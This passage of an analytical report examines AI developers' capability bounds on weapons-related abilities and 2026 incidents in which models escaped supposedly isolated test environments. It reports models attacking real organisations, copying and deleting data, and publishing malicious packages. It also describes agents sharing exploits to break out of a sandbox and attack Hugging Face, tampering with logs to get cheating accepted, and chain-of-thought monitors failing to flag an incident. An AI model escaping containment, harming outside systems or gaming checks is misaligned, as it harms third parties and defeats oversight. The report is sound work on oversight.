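The choice of *x* is the weaker part of the method. After 1,000 failure-free flights, a doubt of 1 per cent gives a worst-case risk of about 4 in a million, and a doubt of 50 per cent gives about 280 in a million. An operator seeking permission has a reason to prefer the smaller doubt. The evidence in the safety case does not settle which value is right, because software assurance consists largely of examining requirements, specifications and code, as Littlewood and Strigini (2014) observe, whereas a failure probability concerns what happens when the software runs repeatedly.

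The City researchers reply that their method at least requires little input. A standard Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and experts struggle to give even one or two. People often fill in the rest with a mathematically convenient curve, which adds assumptions nobody has justified. When the record contains few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

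They also propose basing *x* on historical data. In the talk accompanying their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues advised regulators to study how often safety claims had proved wrong for each kind of system. Zhao and colleagues would start from the share of similar systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults, then allow for weaknesses in the data. Strigini's group plans to analyse airworthiness directives, the orders that aviation authorities issue when they find a dangerous flaw in an approved aircraft.

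That is better than a guess, but the history includes only the wrong claims that somebody discovered. Before July 2008, anyone counting failed assumptions about fuel-pool absorbers would have counted the Carborundum at Palisades as a success. A regulator should therefore treat the historical rate as a minimum for *x*, especially in an industry that seldom checks its assumptions.

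## Capability limits in AI developers' safety reports

AI developers replace their models too quickly to build up a long failure-free record on any one of them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests before release, and use them to argue that a model cannot do a specific dangerous task. Researchers call this an inability argument, and its conclusion a capability bound.

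### How the argument works

An inability argument has three premises:

1. To cause the harm, someone would need the model to do a certain task.
2. In tests, the model could not do that task, or a safer task that stands in for it.
3. Nobody will get much more out of the model than the testers did, at least until the next test.

The third premise is the bounding assumption. It depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. A cautious developer would add an allowance for people who are better at this than its own testers:

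measured capability + allowance for better elicitation ≤ dangerous level

Suppose a model completes 50 per cent of the test tasks and experts consider 80 per cent dangerous. Adding an allowance of 15 points brings the assumed capability to 65 per cent, which leaves a margin of 15 points.

The argument entered AI safety through a group of papers in 2024. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for releasing a model into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then built a template for an inability argument about hacking, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes. The template starts from the ways a model could help an attacker, represents each with test tasks, and links the results to the claim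 that the model is safe.

### What the developers' frameworks ask for

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave figures for the third premise. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. It aimed to set its warning threshold a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that only just stayed under the threshold should therefore still be below the dangerous level at the next test.

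Version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on an earlier Claude model, it puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on all its models, normally every three to six months. It also publishes a system card (a report on tests and safeguards) with each new model. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so crossing a threshold no longer has the same automatic consequence.

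Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes one example, a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Google DeepMind leaves a safety margin by setting alert thresholds below these levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous.

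OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. A capability bound on one model can therefore be weak evidence about the next model's capabilities.

### The bound on Claude Opus 5.5

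Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop a new weapon, from design to deployment.

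Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities because its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1 and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The bound on Opus 5.5's capabilities therefore relies on the tests of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes in detail.

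The automated tests provide little support for the bound, because Mythos 5.1 passed most of them. The table compares its results with the levels Anthropic had called notable.

| Automated test | Threshold it concerns | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
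| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than three quarters of 57 skilled people | Reached |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Reached |

In the RNA test, the model had measurements for some sequences and had to predict the scores of others, then design new sequences that would score highly. One of its eight prediction attempts beat the best human. Anthropic calls both CB-2 tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators. Failing either one would therefore have been good evidence that the model lacked the capability, but if it passes, that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

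Experts in biology and chemistry used a Claude model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

Anthropic identified four disqualifying weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 from this work and two other exercises. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It accepted weak plans and underestimated obstacles until someone challenged it. It sometimes misreported what published studies had found, and it presented guesses as firm figures.

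One of those exercises suggests the opposite. Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, gave five biologists with doctorates 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each worked with an expert in using AI models, and two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model.

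Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This comes close to the description of CB-2, but it is not proof, because there were only five teams, the task ended with a plan on paper, and a specialist with a doctorate is not necessarily one of the best in the world. Small numbers also weaken the evidence for the bound, since three chemists whose figures range from 0 to 3 cannot establish much.

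Two of the four weaknesses may also matter less for the people CB-2 concerns. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and that the model readily revised its plans when challenged. A well-resourced team would probably include such users. The model's lack of new ideas supports the bound better, because neither specialists nor generalists could get ideas from it that they did not already have.

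### The allowance for better elicitation

Anthropic made a real effort to bring out what Mythos 5.1 could do. Red teamers generally had web search and research tools, and they used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. For the RNA test, the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (pieces of text), while people were told to spend no more than two to three hours.

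A second version of the RNA test allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, so the shorter test had not found the model's limit. The results do not show whether the time, the tokens or the reports made the difference.

The helpful-only version also came from an earlier point in training. Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. If so, the tests understated what the final model can do and made it look safer than it is. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

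Anthropic reports that better prompts and tools reduced the weaknesses somewhat, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". It does not quantify this judgement about the allowance, so nobody outside the company can work out how much better at elicitation an attacker would have to be before the bound failed. EDF's forecasts for Hunterston B, whatever their faults, stated how many cracked bricks the company expected and how many it could tolerate.

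### Who checked it, and what would trigger a new test

Outsiders supplied some of the evidence. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, provided unpublished sequences and graded the RNA results, and independent experts graded the crop-disease plans. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the newer model's outside evaluators.

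METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Its work did not cover weapons, and it wrote that it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. In nuclear safety terms, it carried the burden of proof and also decided whether it had met that burden. It set its own standard of proof too, and says it holds its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" without giving a confidence level.

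New models are the main reason for new tests. Anthropic tests several saved versions of a model during training and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend across earlier versions. If a model does not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip the most laborious tests, such as trials that compare people with and without the model, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The Risk Reports are another opportunity to reassess capabilities. The latest, from August 2026, covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so it predates the release of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

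The process that Anthropic describes sets no deadline for retesting a released model and does not require a retest when someone finds a better way of using it. If a user found such a method the day after release, the bound on the model's capabilities would stay in force until Anthropic chose to retest the model or released the next one.

Comparing each model only with the last can also miss a large cumulative change. Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had already called its CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models when it released Mythos 5 in June. In the invented example above, five successive gains of 3 points would use up the whole margin of 15, although no single gain would look alarming. Anthropic does rerun tests on each model, which helps, but models now pass most of the automated ones, so those tests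 can no longer show how close a model is to the threshold.

### The same model with a different result

A capability bound still needs checking after a model is released, because it concerns what people can do with the model. That can change even if the developer doesn't alter the model, which, unlike a part in a nuclear plant, does not weaken with age.

The ARC Prize Foundation showed this in September 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to its task and manages what it can see and remember. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text available to it as it works.

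The difference is 37 points. In the invented example, a gain that large would far exceed the 15-point allowance and take the model from 50 to 87 per cent, past the dangerous level. ARC-AGI-3 has nothing to do with weapons, and a change of harness will often matter much less. Still, a tester who had only the standard harness would have badly underestimated what Astra could do, and could not have discovered the error from the 62.7 per cent score.

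A model's running cost also matters because it determines how many attempts a user can afford. If a model succeeds at a task in 5 per cent of attempts and the user can recognise a success, eight attempts give a 34 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁸), and 13 give 49 per cent. Opus 5.5 costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, so the money that bought eight attempts now buys about 13. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepted Anthropic's reasoning that Opus 5 could not be over a threshold that the similar Mythos 5 had not reached, but only if somebody had confirmed that Opus 5's higher speed and lower price did not matter.

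Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to its policy. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that tracks companies' documents, explains that the earlier wording focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, the threshold depends on whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist.

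Anthropic calls this a clarification. Some models might meet one version of the threshold but not the other, since a model can greatly help a team without replacing its best scientist. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet placed it below CB-2. A clearer threshold is easier to test against, but comparing a finding from early 2026 with a later one requires checking which wording applied to each.

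### A trial that aged quickly

The best evidence of how much a model helps would come from people working in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a randomised trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the other had the internet. The researchers preregistered their plan, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

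| Result | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row corresponds to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so it can hardly show a difference in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

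A developer could fairly cite this as evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of virologists, but not as proof that the models had no effect, because the data would also fit an increase of two and a half times. The upper end of the range is the relevant figure for a safety case.

The trial provides much less evidence about the models of late 2026. The participants finished more than a year ago, using models that developers have since replaced several times. People have also had another year to learn how to use AI. As of early October 2026, no randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have come out.

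Such trials are likely to keep lagging behind model releases. This one took about three months in the laboratory and another six to reach publication, while Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The trial also concerned novices and known methods, which CB-1 covers, so it provides no direct evidence on whether a model could replace a leading expert.

### Assuming the worst and assuming a limit

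Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed its CB-1 threshold, so it assumes that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have. It took the same approach in 2025, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people acquire weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

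If an assumption of this kind is wrong, the model is less dangerous than the developer thought, and users face unnecessary restrictions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had changed the safeguards to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much harmless work. Fable is the general-use version of the Mythos models. The loosened safeguards still barred fields such as virology and toxicology.

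For CB-2, Anthropic assumes a limit on the model's capabilities. If that assumption is wrong, the model is more dangerous than the safety case allows, so the assumption needs confirmation, whereas a conservative one would not. The operator at Palisades switched from an assumption that needed confirmation to a conservative one when it stopped counting on its fuel-pool panels, and it no longer had to know how much boron was left in them.

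If a developer assumes that its model has dangerous capabilities, safety depends on the safeguards, which still need to be checked. Anthropic lists automatic filters, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Monitoring can test all of these during operation, and an attempt to get past a filter is much easier to observe than a capability that nobody has yet elicited.

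Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but gave it the expanded biological safeguards it uses for Fable 5 and 5.1, which go beyond those on earlier models it treated as CB-1. This reduces the harm if the model has in fact reached CB-2. How much depends on whether the safeguards would stop a patient, well-funded team, and Anthropic has not described them as sufficient for a CB-2 model.

### The objection from safety engineering

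Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object to how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. The 2024 papers justified using safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification holds only if AI researchers also adopt the methods those industries use.

On this view, what AI safety cases lack most is attention to the whole life of the system. In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, while AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release. An aircraft engine is considered safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests are one part of the evidence. An AI developer that relies on an inability argument is in effect saying that it looked for dangerous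 behaviour and did not find enough of it.

They also criticize the structure of the arguments. In the hacking template, for example, a claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough. That missing step is the one that mattered for Mythos 5.1, which passed both CB-2 tests. Anthropic explained in prose why the model could still be below CB-2.

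Habli and colleagues add that a model causes harm only when someone with bad intentions and access to materials uses it, so a statement about the model's capability already contains assumptions about society. They would combine the argument about the model with arguments about the surrounding system, including monitoring and human oversight. For a capability bound, this would mean writing down the assumed attacker, budget and tools, any of which could change after release.

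The critics' case is weaker when they use other industries as the standard. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety, and that they can become a paperwork exercise. The operators of Davis-Besse and Palisades left important assumptions unchecked despite decades of engineering practice. Feakins and colleagues recognise that the AI literature mentions monitoring after release and includes rigorous tests, but they criticise it for concentrating on the decision to release and giving too little attention to evidence from the rest of the system's life.

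*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes a way to keep a safety case up to date after release, using methods from self-driving cars. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in its safety case and sets a limit for each indicator. When an indicator passes its limit, software flags the claims that depend on it, and people have to revise the case. The paper applies the method to the hacking template.

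The CB-2 bound could have such indicators. One might be the score on a fixed set of harmless biology tasks, rerun monthly with the best harness then available, and another the cost of reaching a given score. A jump like the one ARC Prize Foundation recorded would show up within weeks and would be a reason to repeat the expert tests, although neither indicator would measure the ability to make a weapon.

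### The developers' grounds for testing before release

Developers have reasons to concentrate on the period before release. They have the most control then, because a company that finds a problem can delay the model or add safeguards before anyone has used it. Some of the alternatives are also poor. A year without a biological attack would provide little evidence about CB-2, since such attacks are rare, few people may try, and those who do will hide their preparations. As the calculations on unnoticed failures showed, a clean record is weak evidence of safety if most failures would go unseen.

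Anthropic also argues from experience that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers who know these systems well. An attacker would face the same difficulty, probably with less practice. This is a fair point about the typical attacker, but the bound has to hold for the most skilled one. In a review of Opus 5, thezvi similarly argues that what matters is how much a smart user can get out of a model, regardless of the mistakes it made in testing.

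A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can also tighten the safeguards later. EDF could not reach the closure head at Flamanville during operation, but Anthropic can change its filters in an afternoon if it learns that the CB-2 bound is wrong. An error is therefore less harmful if the company discovers it before an attacker does and nobody has stolen the model.

Anthropic may already be able to check whether the bound holds through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets vetted scientists use Mythos 5.1 with fewer biology restrictions. If a team of generalists in the program completed work that normally requires one of a handful of specialists, that would be direct evidence against the bound. The evidence would come from legitimate research, under better conditions than a 16-hour exercise. Anthropic would need to ask these users what they had achieved and decide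 in advance which answers would make it test the model again.

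## AI test environments assumed to be isolated

Developers who measure how well a model can hack usually switch off the safeguards that would block it. This measures the model's abilities more accurately, but the test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems. In 2026, the assumption that test environments were isolated proved false at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations from test machines that should have been offline, and the company took about seven months to notice the first case. OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) found their own way out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

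### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection.

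That disclosure, on 30 July, covered three incidents. Anthropic added a fourth in September.

| Model | Date in 2026 | What it did | Did it stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | Broke into outside systems | No, but it had first tried to abort the task |
| Opus 4.7 | April to July | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | No, in any of four runs |
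| Mythos 5 | April to July | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security firm's database | No |
| Internal research model | June | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |

Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a reasonable way to treat a mistake shared with a contractor, but it doesn't settle who should have confirmed that the machines were offline. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet connection among the steps that could have prevented the incidents, so apparently neither company had made them. Nobody had to prove that an environment was isolated before a model started work in it.

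### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic had the evidence from the start because it kept transcripts of what its models wrote and did. But according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, using automated methods after the tests had finished.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts more fully. Anthropic began on 23 July, found possible cases and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. The search exposed an error that had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

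The search was incomplete, however. Anthropic used an AI agent to select the runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from other machines that were also online. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found the January incident among them. The review had therefore repeated part of the original mistake by being wrong about which machines had a connection.

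Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier search provided, although it depends on one Claude model detecting misconduct by another.

Network logs would have been a more direct record, since they show what a machine connected to regardless of what the model wrote. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in August whether anyone had collected such logs, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone had noticed unexpected traffic before 23 July. Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that the company had not answered. Anthropic conceded in its July post that both companies could have reviewed logs more thoroughly, which suggests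 that some existed.

### OpenAI's sandbox had passed its tests

OpenAI had better grounds for assuming its test environment was isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer in which an agent works. But agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online.

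One warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using internet access it should not have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but according to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity knocked out the package service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

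Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but an agent succeeded just after midnight on 8 July. A simple connection test on 6 July could therefore have given a correct result that was out of date two days later.

Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access two days later, according to Dubach's online summary of the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion only on 20 July,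 while investigating an alert about its own infrastructure.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer disclosed it | Time to discovery | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first known incident | January | August | September | About 7 months | About 8 months |
| Anthropic: earliest of the other three | April | 24 July | 30 July | About 3 months | 3 to 4 months |
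| OpenAI: agents reach the internet | 26 May | Late May, by one team | 26 August | A few days at most | 3 months |
| OpenAI: agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 10 days |

OpenAI looks better than Anthropic in the last row, but the row above it is more troubling. Someone at OpenAI knew in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents could get online. The company had monitoring that could disprove its assumption but did not act on the result. Similarly, the NRC had reports of rust and boric acid at Davis-Besse before anyone looked under the deposits.

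OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had at the time would probably have done less well, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make them better at spotting this sort of behaviour.

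In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an outside investigation that involved a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in their report. Their review covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it did not include the warnings in May.

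### Whether the model's own restraint can be a second layer

Anthropic's first account of its incidents suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, and that the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its mistake. If models reliably behaved like this, an open connection would do much less harm, and a developer could count their restraint as a backup to isolation.

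By September, Anthropic had conceded that it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped in the original run, continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

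Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic cautions that models may act differently in a real environment. Even so, a model's restraint is a poor reason to leave a connection unchecked if it might fail 30 per cent of the time.

The same weakness can affect monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and so detected no real harm. A network log would not have had this problem. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

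Logs can confirm that a test environment is isolated only if the model under test cannot change them. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the test's scorer accept cheating.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused cyber evaluations by outside partners and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a pause in training. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed.

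Partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

- By default, the test environment has no outside connection except to the model itself, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- The partner first has the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- During the test, a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.
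- The partner confirms that the task can be solved.

The last practice matters because agents that cannot solve a task tend to look for another way. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents are therefore more likely to try to get past the isolation when a task is impossible than when it is an ordinary one.

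Anthropic also wants prompts to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, while the false claim gives the model a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the simulation.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

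A less conspicuous but possibly more important change is that when a severe alert reaches OpenAI's staff, they should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on 27 June responders apparently needed a reason to stop the run.

In September, OpenAI proposed something similar for training as a whole. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety cases covering alignment training (which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend), containment and monitoring before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. A developer would have to argue in advance that its containment is adequate, which neither company's procedures seem to have required for the tests that went wrong. How much this helps depends on who judges the argument and whether a failed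 check during a run would stop the run.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. This investigation is separate from METR's 5 November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the 5 November report by promising a company report "in the coming weeks" with new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

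### Was isolation a bound?

In Anthropic's case, isolation was hardly a conservative bound, because "this machine is offline" doesn't deliberately overstate the risk. It describes a configuration, which somebody could have tested by trying to reach a harmless outside address from the machine. A script could run that test every day with almost no effort.

At least 173 days passed between the January incident and 23 July, when Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations. With daily checks, a fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed on average for 12 hours, half the time between checks. That would still have been too slow to prevent some of the harm, because the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and the malicious package was public for only about an hour. Checking before every run and using a monitor that can block connections during the run works better, and Anthropic has now adopted both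 measures.

OpenAI assumed that no agent would be able to find a way out, which was closer to a real bound. That bound depends partly on the agents' capability, so the margin shrinks with each more capable model even if the sandbox doesn't change. It also depends on the number of agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 1,000 can find a particular weakness and that the agents search independently. A trial with 100 agents would miss the weakness about 90 per cent of the time (0.999 to the power 100). With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70 per cent, and if the agents can share what they learn, only one needs to find it.

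A regulator would therefore have little reason to be patient with an error like Anthropic's. The closure head at Flamanville was hard to inspect and slow to replace, but a test environment's internet connection is easy to check and quick to fix. A regulator could require a recorded check before each run and treat a missing record as a failed check.

It could be somewhat more patient with a claim like OpenAI's, because no test can prove that a sandbox has no unknown flaws. Permitting one run at a time would make sense here, as it did for the graphite cores at Hunterston B, with a new attempt to break the sandbox whenever the model or the software around it changes. OpenAI reached a similar view in its technical report, where it argues that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough and recommends having AI agents attack the defences continuously. The permission would also need to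 lapse as soon as anyone saw an agent online without authorisation, which would have required OpenAI to stop in late May.

Developers could object that strict isolation makes tests less realistic, and so less informative about what their models can do. Anthropic also raises this trade-off, and some evaluations need internet access. In one by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions. For such tests, the developer would have to show that it can detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted targets. Anthropic says it will work with evaluators case by case to determine whether the evaluators can do that reliably.

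## What AI laws and codes require developers to prove and monitor

The checks that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted after their models attacked real systems are company policy, which the companies can change. Binding duties come from the European Union's AI Act and from state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Six US technology companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026.

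How these laws and codes treat an unconfirmed bound depends on whether the developer must justify safety before release, whether it must check its assumptions afterwards, how often it must renew the justification, and whether an authority can stop a model because confirmation is missing. By comparison, a British nuclear operator needs a licence before it can operate.

### The EU's requirements before release

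The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning broadly the most capable ones. Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the code's Safety and Security chapter. A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*. The burden of proof is on the developer in both cases.

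Every signatory to the Code must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. Signing therefore commits a developer to at least four capability bounds.

Each bound needs a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and "under-elicitation of model evaluations". The developer's testers must also be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a developer could describe it in words, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1.

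By the time it releases a model, the developer must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including the margins. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is probably the most useful duty in the Code, because the developer has to write down in advance what would prove its bound wrong.

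The AI Office does not have to approve the report. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and may then release the model. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

### Monitoring and renewal under the Code

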